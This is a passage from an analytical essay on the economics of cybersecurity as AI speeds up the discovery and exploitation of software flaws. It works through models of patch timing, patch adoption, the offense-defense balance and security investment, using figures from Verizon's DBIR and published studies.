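AI also raises C_pub by letting attackers turn a published patch into an exploit more quickly. If C_pub is $1 million and C_priv is $250,000, publishing makes sense only if p is above 80 percent. If users install patches fast enough to cut C_pub to $200,000, that threshold falls to about 44 percent. The benefit of finding flaws therefore depends heavily on how quickly users install the patches.

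### Will the surge level off?

The number of disclosed flaws has outpaced forecasts. In mid-2026, FIRST, an international association of security teams, raised its forecast for the year by 46 percent, to about 66,000 CVEs, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of publicly disclosed flaws passed 100,000 on November 13. FIRST's forecasters attributed part of the growth to organizations clearing backlogs of catalog entries and to more thorough reporting of flaws in open-source software, so not all of it came from AI.

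Microsoft averaged about 100 flaws a month before June and had more than ten times as many in October, according to Dontje (2026) in *There's only so much code*, a post for Cisco Talos. Talos expects the surge to level off because, Hinton reports, AI will eventually have worked through the old code. Companies can search old code quickly. *From Flashlight to Floodlight* reports that Cisco used AI to scan 6.7 billion lines, which led to 4,000 security fixes.

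A simple model shows what leveling off would mean. Suppose programmers add 200 findable flaws a month, and people find and fix 2 percent of the existing ones each month. The stock settles at 10,000 flaws, where monthly fixes equal new flaws. If AI then raises the share found and fixed to 20 percent, people fix 2,000 flaws in the first month. After a year, the stock has fallen to about 1,600 and monthly fixes to about 320. Eventually fixes return to 200 a month, but the stock is only 1,000.

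The monthly count of published flaws ends up where it began, even though the software has a tenth as many findable flaws as before. The count is therefore a poor measure of security. It can surge while software is getting safer, and its return to normal doesn't necessarily mean the effort has failed.

The result depends on people fixing the flaws they find. If reports pile up instead, the flaws stay in the software and more people may know about them. The model also assumes that only new code adds findable flaws. If a better AI system makes another 5,000 old flaws findable, the surge starts again. A leveling off in discoveries could therefore mean only that current AI systems have found what they can.

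### More code, written by AI

The number of flaws could also keep growing because AI makes software so cheap to write. If programmers in the example added 400 flaws a month instead of 200, the stock would settle at 2,000, twice as many as before but still far below the original 10,000. Faster searching can make up for a lot of new code if someone searches that code.

How many flaws AI adds depends on both the amount of code and its quality. If AI leads people to produce five times as much code with half as many flaws per line, they will add two and a half times as many flaws. In his April 2026 Schneier on Security essay *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Bruce Schneier describes the programs AI writes on demand as generally full of vulnerabilities. He blames both the models and users who do not understand security, but gives no measured flaw rate. The strongest agents' mistakes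 on PatchBench are some indirect evidence, but those repairs were unusually hard, so we can infer little from them about the flaw rate in ordinary new code.

Human programmers do not set an especially high standard for secure code. Shi and colleagues found that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors, even in projects that have become more secure overall. Schneier expects AI to get better at writing secure code, partly because tools that find flaws can help train models to avoid them. Developers can also have AI check code before release, as Mozilla plans to do, so fewer new flaws reach users.

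Many flaws in AI-written software may never appear in the CVE catalog. FIRST's forecasters expect people to generate more small, single-purpose programs, whose flaws no one will enter there. Schneier thinks such programs are harder to attack, because outsiders usually cannot see the code and each flaw affects only one user or organization. But some of these programs will stay in use for years, and others will end up in shared libraries where attackers can study them. The number of published flaws could therefore level off while the total keeps rising.

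### Devices, custom systems and logic errors

Browsers and major operating systems are the strongest candidates for running out of flaws, because many people search them and their vendors can ship fixes. Schneier notes that the software in internet-connected cameras, cars and industrial equipment tends to be of lower quality, often has no security team and sometimes cannot be patched. AI might find every flaw in an old camera without making it any safer if those flaws can't be patched.

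Industrial control systems are also updated less often. RAND found that they received minor software updates every 178 days on average, compared with every 20 days for mobile phones. If updates come at regular intervals, a finished fix waits an average of 10 days for the next phone update and 89 days for the next control-system update. Data on Chrome and Android suggest that by then, most of the people who were going to rediscover the flaw would have done so.

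Fewer outsiders look for flaws in custom systems, such as a company's own billing software. Attackers may not have the code, but the company has to pay for the whole search itself, whereas a search of Firefox protects everyone who uses the browser.

Some of the hardest flaws to find are logic errors, in which the program runs as written but follows the wrong rule. A website might let any logged-in customer read another customer's invoice by changing a number in the address. Nothing crashes, so an automated search has no obvious sign of the flaw. An AI system could recognize this flaw because most websites should keep invoices private, but it would have more trouble with a rule specific to one company. Schneier expects attackers to turn to such loopholes, and to deceiving users, as ordinary coding errors become scarcer.

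### Removing whole classes of flaw

Developers can remove many flaws without finding each one. Many serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. Programmers have to prevent these errors themselves in languages such as C, but memory-safe languages such as Rust block most of them automatically. If 60 of a program's 100 flaws are memory errors, a rewrite in Rust could remove nearly all 60, including those no one has found.

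The benefit of rewriting software in a safer language varies by program. *Categorizing OpenBSD Bugs*, a small and informal analysis, found that memory errors caused only a minority of OpenBSD's security bugs, and that their share was less than half of what Microsoft and Mozilla had found in their own software. A rewrite would not rule out the kinds of error behind most of OpenBSD's security bugs, and it could add new flaws. In Ozment and Schechter's study, the original OpenBSD code had 8.6 reported flaws per million lines, while the code added or changed in the next version had 33. That version introduced new encryption software, which may have attracted more scrutiny. Still, replacing code that people have searched for flaws for years carries some risk, even if the new language is safer.

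Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program's code satisfies a precise specification, written by developers, of what it must and must not do. A computer can check the proof, which covers every possible input, whereas a search for flaws can try only some of them. Verification could even rule out a logic error like the one with the invoices, if the specification included the rule that customers may see only their own. It doesn't protect against violations of a rule that no one thought to include, or against hardware that behaves differently from what the proof assumes.

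## Why do available patches go uninstalled?

A patch protects an organization only once it is installed, and many organizations take weeks to install one or never do. Verizon's annual study of data breaches found that organizations took a median of 43 days in 2025 to fully patch a flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, up from 32 days the year before (CyberScoop, *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*). The more than 13,000 organizations in the study fully patched only 26 percent of these flaws, down from 38 percent. They partly patched another 58 percent and left 16 percent unpatched (Culafi, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). Attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 31 percent of breaches, and for the first time in the study's 19 years this was more common than using stolen credentials. The data predate the latest AI models (Verizon,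 *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds*, 2026).

The 26 percent figure may make organizations look more careless than they are. Fully patching a flaw means patching every affected machine. If each flaw affects 100 machines and an organization has a 98 percent chance of patching each machine, it will fully patch only 13 percent of its flaws. Still, an attacker may need only one unpatched machine.

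The security company Qualys gave Verizon records that count each flaw on each machine separately. Abbasi (2026) reports in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that 35 percent of these cases were still open four weeks after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27 percent in 2024. About 9 percent, or 47 million cases, had no prospect of a fix under current practices. Verizon suggests that patching may have a "speed of light", a limit set by human review, maintenance schedules and approvals.

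The evidence for a fixed limit on patching is weak. Organizations closed about 343 million cases within four weeks, up from 216 million a year earlier, but they still fell behind because the total number of cases rose faster, from 296 million to 527 million. Some of this growth may come from Qualys scanning more machines, since the median organization had only 45 percent more listed flaws to patch (16, up from 11). Qualys also sells automated patching, so it has an interest in concluding that people cannot keep up.

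### When it pays to wait

Installing a patch takes staff time, may require shutting a system down, and sometimes breaks something. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, argued that administrators who delay are often making a rational choice. In their model, an administrator should install a patch at the earliest time t, counted from its release, when

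p_fail(t)·R + K ≤ p_breach(t)·L.

Here p_fail is the chance that the patch has a fault no one has noticed yet, R is the cost of recovering from a faulty patch, and K is the cost of installing it. p_breach is the chance of a breach without the patch, and L is the cost of that breach. The left side falls as other people try the patch and report problems, while the right side rises as exploits spread.

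To estimate p_fail, Beattie and colleagues examined 136 catalog entries from 1999 to 2001. Vendors had released patches for 112 of them and later revised or withdrew 20, or about 18 percent. Half of the 20 faults were found within 17.5 days, but one took 500 days. The researchers had no usable data on p_breach, which they said each site must estimate for itself. They suggested that administrators who could not do so install patches after 10 or 30 days, because the discovery of faults slowed at around those points.

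Their rule compares installing the patch today with never installing it, but the administrator can also install it tomorrow. Waiting a day makes sense if that day's fall in p_fail times R is greater than that day's chance of a breach times L. The cost K drops out because the administrator pays it either way. In Beattie and colleagues' data, p_fail fell by about half a percentage point a day over the first 17.5 days. If a faulty patch would cost a company $10,000 to recover from, waiting a day saves it about $51 on average. If a breach would cost it $1 million, it should wait only while the daily chance of a breach is below about 1 in 20,000. For a hospital that would lose $500,000 if a faulty patch stopped its work, waiting a day saves about $2,550 on average, so with the same breach cost the threshold rises to about 1 in 390.

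When exploits arrive within hours, waiting no longer makes sense for either. If a server open to the Internet has a 1-in-200 chance of a breach on the first day, a day's delay costs $5,000 in expected losses, more than even the hospital gains by waiting. Beattie and colleagues treated immediate patching as one extreme of their model, suited to sites with a very high risk of attack and enough staff to test patches quickly. Now that attackers can often build an exploit within days of a patch, many more systems are near that extreme, and a standard delay of 10 or 30 days is poor advice for them.

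It may still be good advice for systems that attackers cannot easily reach, and for most flaws, which attackers never use. *Optimal Policies for Security Patch Management* compares policies that rely on a single measure, such as elapsed time or severity, and finds that some are never optimal and none suits every system. Verizon recommends starting with flaws that attackers have used recently. Culafi reports that the chance of renewed exploitation drops after about 30 days without an attack, again after 90 days and again after about nine months. After a year, it is about the same as for a flaw that no one has ever exploited. Some of the 47 million open cases may therefore be reasonable to leave open. But this pattern may not last now that AI makes old flaws easier to try.

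AI could also change p_fail, the chance that a patch is faulty. If vendors release more AI-written patches without having more time to review them, p_fail could rise. Careful administrators would then have a reason to wait longer before installing patches, even as the threat of attack pushes them to install sooner.

Waiting to install a patch helps only if others install it first. *To Patch, or not To Patch?* (2023) describes how administrators share reports of faulty patches on blogs, forums and mailing lists until they reach a rough consensus about the risk. Those who install early therefore test the patch for everyone else, and no one pays them for it. Beattie and colleagues noted in a footnote that their advice to wait would become much less effective if everyone followed it. This is the kind of free riding Varian described, so voluntary testing will tend to be too slow.

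### Users who ignore the risk to others

An unpatched machine can also infect other machines. Microsoft released a patch for a serious Windows flaw on March 14, 2017. WannaCry spread through that flaw two months later and made news worldwide, yet NotPetya was still able to spread through it a month after that.

*Network Software Security and User Incentives* (August and Tunca, 2006) models users who weigh the cost of patching against their own risk and ignore the risk to everyone else. The more users leave a flaw unpatched, the more likely an attack is to reach each of them. In the model, only users who value the software highly patch it, because they have more to lose.

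A simplified version shows how this works. Let everyone use the software, and let v, the value a user puts on it, be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a share u of users is unpatched, an unpatched user expects to lose A·u·v. Patching costs c. A user therefore patches when A·u·v is greater than c. The user who is just indifferent has a value of v = u, since everyone below that value is unpatched, so Au² = c and

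u = √(c/A).

*Market Segmentation and Software Security* (August, Dao and Kim, 2018) cites studies showing that the usual process of testing and installing patches costs on the order of $1,000 per server. If c is $1,000 and A is $4,000, half of the users stay unpatched, and patching and attacks together cost an average of $750 per user. That average would be lowest, at $728, with 41 percent unpatched. Forcing everyone to patch would cost $1,000 per user, so in this example a mandate is worse than letting users choose.

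If automation cuts the cost of patching to $100, the average total cost falls to about $92, which is a large improvement. But the unpatched share falls only to 16 percent, by about two thirds rather than nine tenths. Each user who patches makes it safer for others not to, so some people will skip even a very cheap patch. The simplified model probably understates the problem, because it counts only losses to unpatched users of the same software. When Maersk's ports stopped, its customers suffered too, whatever software they had installed.

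August and Tunca compared four policies: leaving the choice to users, requiring them to patch, paying them a rebate for patching, and taxing use of the software. For software that a company sells, the rebate did best when both the risk and the cost of patching were high, and leaving the choice to users did best when either was low. For free software, a tax usually did best because it discouraged the users who cared least about the software and were least likely to patch it. In Government Technology's *Using Software Security Patches*, Tunca advised vendors to spend money on making patches easier to install and more reliable. That lowers the cost of patching for everyone without driving customers away.

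A vendor's release schedule also affects its customers' costs. *Security Patch Management* (Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Zhang, 2008) studied how often a vendor releases patches and how often a firm installs them. Total losses were lowest when the two schedules matched, but they did not always match when the vendor and the firm decided separately. The vendor could bring the schedules together by paying part of the firm's installation costs. Making the vendor pay for part of the damage from breaches was not enough by itself. This makes sense because compensation after a breach does not make a patch cheaper to install, and a firm that expects compensation may be in less of a hurry to install it.

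### What automation can remove

No one at Equifax seems to have weighed these costs and decided to wait. A patch for the flaw that attackers used came out in March 2017, two months before they began to reach the company's data, according to Fortune's *Equifax hack lasted for 76 days compromised 148 million people* (2018). Company policy called for installing critical patches within 48 hours. eSecurity Planet's *The IT Security Mistakes that Led to the Equifax Breach* explains that Equifax sent its administrators a notice, but the person responsible for the website the attackers entered never got it. The company then scanned its systems for the flaw but did not find it. It did not install the patch until August.

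Software can do much of the work that failed here. A program that keeps a current list of every machine, and of the software components on each, could have matched the announcement to the website without relying on an email. Automation can also reduce three other costs:

- Testing: an AI agent could copy a system, install the patch on the copy and check that the organization's own programs still work. This costs labor today, which is a large part of the $1,000 per server.
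- Scheduling: a program can restart servers one at a time during quiet hours, so that the others keep the service running.
- Rollback: if the system can return to its earlier state within minutes, a faulty patch does less harm. When R falls from $10,000 to $500, a day's wait is worth less than $3, and there is almost no reason to delay.

Rollback helps less if a bad update stops the machine from starting. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike automatically sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The crashes grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks. The update was a file describing new attack methods for CrowdStrike's software to look for, rather than a patch. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by then the affected machines could not start normally, and staff had to repair many of them by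 hand.

The CrowdStrike outage is a good argument against updating every machine at once, but a weak argument for waiting weeks. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1 percent of the 8.5 million computers that crashed and watched them for two hours, only about 85,000 would have crashed. A vendor needs only hours to get most of the information that the administrators in Beattie and colleagues' paper waited for, if it releases updates in stages. The vendor also chooses which machines get the update first, so testing no longer depends on volunteers.

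Automatic updates have worked well where vendors control the whole process. Duebendorfer and Frei (2009), in *Why Silent Updates Boost Security*, found that 97 percent of users of Chrome, which updated itself without asking, had a new version within three weeks of its release. Opera users had to reinstall their browser from scratch, and only 24 percent had its new version in that time. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but such a large gap suggests that relying on users to install updates is a major cause of delay.

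Browsers are easy to update because they restart in seconds and rarely break anything else. A business server may run programs that the vendor has never seen, and an update can break them. August and colleagues mention a cryptocurrency exchange that lost $14 million because an update to other software was incompatible with its own process for moving funds. Automatic updates can also deliver an attack, as happened with NotPetya.

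August and colleagues suggest that vendors charge customers for the right to refuse automatic updates and give a discount to those who accept them. Customers with complicated systems would pay to keep control, while those who would otherwise neglect patching would take the lower price. In their model, this pricing leaves far fewer machines unpatched and raises the vendor's profit. It does not always make society better off, because the vendor may set prices that lead some people not to buy the software.

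There is much less evidence about AI systems that install patches on their own. Abbasi argues that only automated patching can close the gap, and a security executive whom Culafi quotes expects agents to detect, rank and fix flaws without waiting for people. Neither gives data on how often such systems succeed or break something. The Claude Security figures cover companies fixing their own code, so they provide little evidence about installing someone else's patch on a live system.

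### What automation leaves in place

Some devices never get a patch because their maker has gone out of business or stopped supporting them. Unless the law requires longer support, the owner has to replace the device or isolate it from the network. AI may make it cheaper to find these devices, but a hospital still has to pay for a new scanner to replace an unsupported one.

Factories and hospitals also have equipment they can't easily stop. If a production line earns $50,000 an hour and a patch requires a two-hour shutdown, installing it costs $100,000 even if AI does all the work for free. A plant that shuts down for maintenance twice a year can install the patch then at little extra cost, so it has a strong reason to wait for months. A second production line would let it patch one while the other runs, but that is a large investment to make for security.

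Certification can cause delays too. Beattie and colleagues noted that regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration required some medical systems to stay in a known configuration. A patch changes the configuration, so someone has to confirm that the device is still safe for patients. AI can prepare the tests and paperwork, but the manufacturer and the regulator still have to accept them.

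Unclear ownership may be the hardest obstacle to remove, because the problem is authority rather than labor. An AI agent can find a vulnerable server in seconds, but someone has to let it restart that server and take the blame if a billing system goes down. In many organizations, the security team knows about the flaw, another department runs the machine, and an outside contractor maintains the software. The department head who approves a restart bears the cost of any downtime but shares the cost of a breach with the whole company. Better information may not be enough, since Equifax did not act on an audit that warned about its patching.

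Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) groups known exploited flaws by type of product. In nearly every category, more than half of the affected machines were unpatched. The share was highest for software development tools, followed by virtualization software, which runs many virtual computers on one physical machine. Restarting that machine can interrupt all of the virtual computers, so downtime may be part of the reason virtualization software goes unpatched, although Tenable does not test this.

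### When patches arrive faster than anyone can install them

An organization can also fall behind because it has too little capacity for the number of patches it receives. In a simple queue, where patches arrive at random at an average rate γ and staff can install them at an average rate μ, the average time from arrival to completion is 1/(μ − γ). If staff can install 10 patches a week and 8 arrive, a patch is installed half a week after it arrives, on average. If arrivals rise by 10 percent, to 8.8 a week, that average rises by two thirds. At 10 a week, the backlog grows without limit. An organization therefore needs spare capacity, which can look like waste in an ordinary week and is easy to cut from a budget.

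*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models open flaws as a queue. A flaw leaves the queue when a defender patches it or an attacker exploits it. The model's inputs are the rates at which new flaws appear, defenders can patch them, and attackers exploit them. The exploitation rate rises with the number of open flaws. The paper then considers what happens when AI quadruples some of these rates.

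| Who uses AI | New flaws per unit of time | Patching capacity | Exploits reported | Exploits needed to balance the flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 5 | 2.5 | 2.06 | 2.5 |
| Both sides | 20 | 10 | 8.24 | 10 |
| Attackers only | 20 | 2.5 | 13.23 | 17.5 |

The last column checks the reported results. In the long run, every flaw that enters the queue has to leave it by being patched or exploited. If 20 arrive and defenders can patch at most 2.5, attackers must exploit at least 17.5. The reported figures are lower, so the simulation seems to lose some flaws. In both the reported and the checked figures, exploits rise fourfold when both sides speed up and six- or sevenfold when only attackers do.

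In the case where both sides use AI, exploits rise because four times as many flaws appear and each is as likely to be exploited as before. Faster patching helps a great deal if the number of new flaws stays the same. In another of the researchers' examples, where 100 flaws appear per unit of time, doubling patching capacity from 100 to 200 cuts the number of exploits from 6.79 to 0.29.

The model exaggerates the danger of a backlog. In the model, every flaw that goes unpatched ends in an exploit, whereas real attackers ignore nearly all flaws. The model also gives every flaw the same urgency, but an organization that patches the few dangerous flaws first can be fairly safe even with a long queue.

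Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, allow many attackers to exploit the same flaw. Each attacker draws in others, for example by sharing a working exploit, and leaves after using it. Let κ be the rate at which the number of attackers grows, after subtracting those who leave. Defenders discover a flaw at rate δ, and their spare patching capacity is μ − γ, as in the simple queue. The expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if

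κ < δ and κ < μ − γ.

Both conditions matter because the number of attackers grows while a flaw remains undiscovered by defenders or unpatched. After a time t, that number has grown roughly in proportion to e^(κt), while the chance that defenders still haven't discovered the flaw has shrunk to e^(−δt). If κ is larger than δ, the few flaws that go unnoticed for a very long time attract so many attackers that the average number per flaw has no limit. The same happens with flaws that go unpatched for too long.

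In Cosandal and colleagues' starting example, κ is 0.15, δ is 0.25 and spare capacity is 0.20, which gives an average of 34 exploits per flaw. They then suppose that AI doubles the rates at which attackers arrive and defenders discover and patch flaws. Spare capacity rises to 1.20, but κ rises to 0.55 and δ only to 0.50. Because κ now exceeds δ, the expected number of exploits becomes infinite. Defenders would have to become more than 2.2 times as fast to keep it finite.

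No real flaw can have infinitely many exploits, since attackers and vulnerable machines are limited in number. In a second version of the model, attackers gradually lose interest, and their numbers no longer grow without limit. The useful result is that the slower of the two defensive steps, discovery and patching, determines whether defenders keep up. With a fixed budget, defenders do best when the discovery rate equals the spare patching capacity. For an organization that installs other people's software, discovery means learning that one of its own machines has the flaw. Equifax failed at that step, so a larger patching team would not have helped.

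Defenders may also be able to use their existing capacity more efficiently. Yun and colleagues trained a program to adjust patching effort as the queue of flaws changed. In a simulation based on records of more than 4,000 flaws in open-source projects, it cut the average number of open flaws by over 90 percent without a larger overall budget. However, those records cover the time developers took to fix their code, not the time users took to install the fixes. Shifting effort between busy and quiet periods cannot do the same for a hospital that can restart its equipment only twice a year.

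## If attack and defense both become cheap, does the gap close?

In the example based on Gordon and Loeb's model, a firm starts with a 20 percent chance of a €5 million breach and spends about €216,000 on security. Cheaper attacks would raise v, the chance of a breach if the firm spends nothing extra. Better tools would raise a, the productivity of its spending. Once the firm has adjusted its budget, its residual risk is

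√(v / (aL)).

If v and a rise by the same proportion, their effects on the firm's risk cancel out. For example, if AI raises both fourfold, the risk stays at 6.3 percent, but the firm's spending rises by €75,000, to about €291,000.

The table compares this firm with a small one that would lose only €300,000 in a breach.

| What changes | Large firm's spending | Large firm's risk | Small firm's spending | Small firm's risk |
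|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €216,000 | 6.3% | €0 | 20.0% |
| Attack pressure rises fourfold | €532,000 | 12.6% | €55,000 | 51.6% |
| Attack pressure and defensive productivity both rise fourfold | €291,000 | 6.3% | €52,000 | 25.8% |
| Defensive productivity rises tenfold | €90,000 | 2.0% | €14,500 | 8.2% |

Equal improvements in attack and defense cancel out only for firms that already had a reason to spend on protection. The small firm had no reason to, because protection cost more than it saved. When attack and defense both improve fourfold, the firm starts spending €52,000, but its risk still rises from 20 to 26 percent.

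If only defense improves, the large firm cuts its security budget by more than half and the small firm starts to spend, yet both become safer. A change in budgets is therefore a poor sign of whether underinvestment is shrinking.

Cheaper defense reduces the harm from externalities without removing them. If a breach costs outsiders as much as it costs the firm, the social optimum is based on a loss of 2L, while the firm counts only L. The firm's residual risk is then √2, or about 1.4, times the social optimum. This ratio is the same for any v and a, as long as both the private and the social optimum involve some spending. With tenfold productivity, the firm accepts a 2 percent risk when 1.4 percent would be best, but this underinvestment costs society about €17,000, down from €54,000. If attack and defense both improve fourfold, the cost stays at €54,000.

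### What the example leaves out

Since v is a probability, it can rise at most fivefold from 20 percent, while the number of attacks could rise far more. The example also assumes that AI makes every euro of security spending more productive. In practice, AI might make flaws a hundred times cheaper to find but not reduce the cost of stopping a production line to install a patch.

The two sides may also improve at different times. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a race to exploit or patch each flaw, in which an AI lab's release policy determines what both sides can do. If attackers have a new model for a year before most firms use it for defense, the second row of the table describes those firms during that year, even if the third row describes them afterward.

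Firms that adopt AI for their own business have more to protect. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) derives a similar square-root rule for them. The rule depends on K, a number that rises with both the AI's capability and the size of the loss from a breach. The best defensive spending is √K − 1 for each unit of AI the firm deploys, or nothing if K is 1 or less. At K = 4, this is one unit of spending per unit of AI, so a firm that doubles its use of AI should also double its defensive spending.

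The most serious omission is how attackers react to what the firm does. In the example, v is the same whether the firm is the best or the worst protected in its industry.

### Attackers who keep trying

Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, added an attacker to Gordon and Loeb's model, borrowing from a Cold War model of weapons deployment. The attacker sees how good the firm's defenses are and decides how many attempts to make. As in Herley's break-even condition, each attempt costs C, succeeds with probability p and earns G if it works, but here the attacker can keep trying the same firm. When p is small, the chance that the attacker eventually gets in is about

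1 − C/(pG),

and the attacker gives up once pG falls to C. The table shows the results when an attempt costs $50 and a success earns $20,000.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attempts the attacker makes | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 95% |
| 1% | 138 | 75% |
| 0.5% | 139 | 50% |
| 0.24% | 0 | 0% |

As defenses improve, the attacker at first makes more attempts, because more of them fail. The number of attempts peaks at 147, which is 37 percent of the 400 that the gain could pay for, and then falls to zero as defenses improve further. If each attempt cost $5,000, the attacker would not attack any of these four firms.

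This makes the firm's spending change much more abruptly. Suppose the large firm faces this attacker, and any one attempt initially has a 20 percent chance of succeeding. Each euro the firm spends reduces its expected loss by only about €0.63, so it does best to spend nothing, and the attacker gets in about 99 percent of the time. If defensive tools become ten times as productive, each euro reduces the expected loss by about €6.25 until spending reaches about €790,000, when the attacker gives up. The firm therefore goes straight from spending nothing to spending enough to deter the attacker completely. Ebel and Mitra found similar jumps in their own examples and concluded that a firm facing a responsive attacker should generally spend much more than Gordon and Loeb's model suggests.

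The model probably overstates how much repeated attempts help an attacker, because it treats each attempt as independent, with the same chance of success. Real attempts tend to fail for the same reason, and each one gives the defender a chance to notice. A 95 percent chance of a breach is more plausible for a firm that doesn't monitor for attacks than for one that learns from the first ten failed attempts.

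### Does more investment favor attackers or defenders?

The offense-defense balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked how it changes when both sides invest more. In their model of software flaws, a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender D. Each side's finds are a random selection, and the defender fixes everything it finds. The attacker then has an expected

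A(N − D)/N

zero-days, as long as neither side's effort exceeds N.

Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them equally hard. If each finds 10, the attacker has 9 zero-days on average, because the two rarely find the same flaws. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the average falls back to 9, and if each finds all 100, it is zero. More searching by both sides therefore helps the attacker until each has found half the flaws, and helps the defender after that.

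In the model, the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, no new flaws appear, and discoveries rise in proportion to effort until no flaws are left. When Garfinkel and Dafoe relaxed these assumptions, diminishing returns to effort did not change the basic pattern, and more overlap between the two sides' discoveries favored the defender. They argue that defenders win in the long run if their tools find most flaws faster than new ones appear.

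They also give general conditions under which growing investment favors attackers first and defenders later. A defender must be able to stop attacks at any point it fully covers, and with enough money it must be able to cover every point. At lower levels of investment, there must be gaps the attacker can use. An attack that fails at every point must also fail overall. Finding a flaw satisfies the first condition only if the patch reaches the machine, and for many organizations it does not.

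Their measure of success may also make the turning point look closer than it is, because it counts zero-days and an attacker may need only one. If each side finds 99 of the 100 flaws, the attacker has just under one zero-day on average, but still has a 99 percent chance of having the one flaw the defender missed.

Missile defense shows how increased investment by both sides can keep favoring the attacker. Suppose an attacker fires 10 missiles at a ship, the ship fires two interceptors at each, and each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of hitting. On average, 0.9 missiles get through. If both sides fire ten times as many, 9 get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever fire enough interceptors to block every path. Detecting intruders may be more like missile defense than like searching for flaws. If an AI monitor misses 1 percent of attacks, a hundred times as many attacks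 will produce a hundred times as many breaches, even with a hundred times as much monitoring.

This assumes that defenders invest. Murphy and Stone object that trailing-edge organizations often don't invest, or can't do it quickly enough. If the attacker goes from finding 10 flaws to 80 and the defender stays at 10, the number of zero-days rises from 9 to 72. Increasing only the attacker's effort never brings the system to the point where scale helps the defender.

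Cost could also keep defenders from reaching that point. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the think tank CNAS, Withers (2025) notes that most automated security tools used to need little computing power, whereas the most capable AI systems need a lot. If a thorough search costs €1,000 per component, a company with 1,000 components needs €1 million to search them all, while an attacker can pick ten and spend €10,000. This worry applies mainly to a company's custom systems.

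Garg and Dev (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks*, are more optimistic about defenders who start behind. They suggest that AI will narrow the gap whichever side is ahead, because the side that is behind has more to gain from it. This is a hypothesis without a formal model, and it depends on diminishing returns for the leading side. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives some reason to doubt it, because in that model fixing each flaw is worth more to the defender when attackers are finding more flaws, so a defender who is already ahead can keep extending that lead.

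### Defenses that attackers learn to beat

Attackers can also spend money on defeating a particular defense. If a company is good at detecting intruders, they work on evasion. If it is good at sorting through alerts, they flood it with false ones. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, builds this into a contest between an attacker and a defender who both invest in AI. In a simplified notation, the chance of a breach is

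q₀h / [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + E)].

Here q₀ is the chance of a breach before either side uses AI, h is the factor by which AI strengthens the attack, and E is the strength of the defender's AI. E rises with the defender's investment and the range of evidence its systems can use, and falls with the attacker's investment.

Suppose q₀ is 20 percent and the defender's investment has brought E to 4, which cuts the risk to 4.8 percent. The attacker then invests and doubles h, raising the risk to 9.1 percent. If the same investment also halves E, the risk rises to 14.3 percent. Bono calls this loss of effectiveness the adversarial discount. A defender with no AI has no such effectiveness to lose, but doubling h still raises its risk from 20 to 33 percent.

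Erosion gives the attacker a reason to invest more when the defender does. The attacker's effort can rise as defenses improve and then fall once they are good enough, as in Ebel and Mitra's model.

Bono's main result concerns a defender with many separate systems, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. It uses an "arms race ratio", which is the effect of one more unit of offensive AI on the risk of a breach, divided by the effect of one more unit of defensive AI. A ratio below 1 favors the defender. Let R₁ be the ratio at the start of the race for a single system. If the defender has a fixed capacity for analyzing evidence and spreads it evenly over N systems, the ratio becomes

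R₁N / (1 + γ(N − 1)).

The number γ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much evidence from one system helps detect attacks on another. For example, an odd login to an email account might lead the defender to check the same employee's laptop. The results below are for 20 systems and an R₁ of 0.5.

| Use of evidence across systems (γ) | Arms race ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 |
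| 1 | 0.5 |

With full sharing, the ratio is the same as for a single system. Bono's claim that this completely neutralizes the attacker's advantage from having more systems to attack is true only of the ratio, because the attacker can still attack all 20 systems. If E is 4 for each system and the attacker has not yet invested, each system has a 4.8 percent chance of a breach, and the chance that at least one is breached is 62 percent. Without sharing, that chance would be 98 percent.

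The result also depends on a shortage of human analysts, which AI might relieve. It matters most when a few analysts have to divide their attention among all the systems. If automated analysis can expand at little cost as the company adds systems, each system keeps its full protection, and the ratio stays at 0.5 even without sharing.

Some of Bono's conclusions are better supported than others. The ratio and its dependence on the number of systems follow directly from the formula for the risk of a breach. Bono also proves that if the contest has a single equilibrium, and both sides keep adjusting smoothly toward their best responses, they will reach it from any starting point. But the proof that there is at most one equilibrium with both sides investing has a gap, because it lets the attacker anticipate how the defender will react. In the equilibrium it is meant to describe, each side takes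 the other's choice as given.

Bono also proves that attackers will switch from complex attacks to simpler ones if the defender shares enough evidence. However, the proof assumes that complex attacks are worthwhile for attackers when the defender shares no evidence and stop being worthwhile when it shares a lot, so the result adds little to the assumption.

Even a stable equilibrium may not last if the technology keeps changing. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) assumes that both sides' capabilities grow over time and argues that the attacker's advantage in causing large, systemic losses compounds. Bono holds the technology fixed and asks where spending settles, so the two conclusions are compatible.

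### Making an attack not worth the effort

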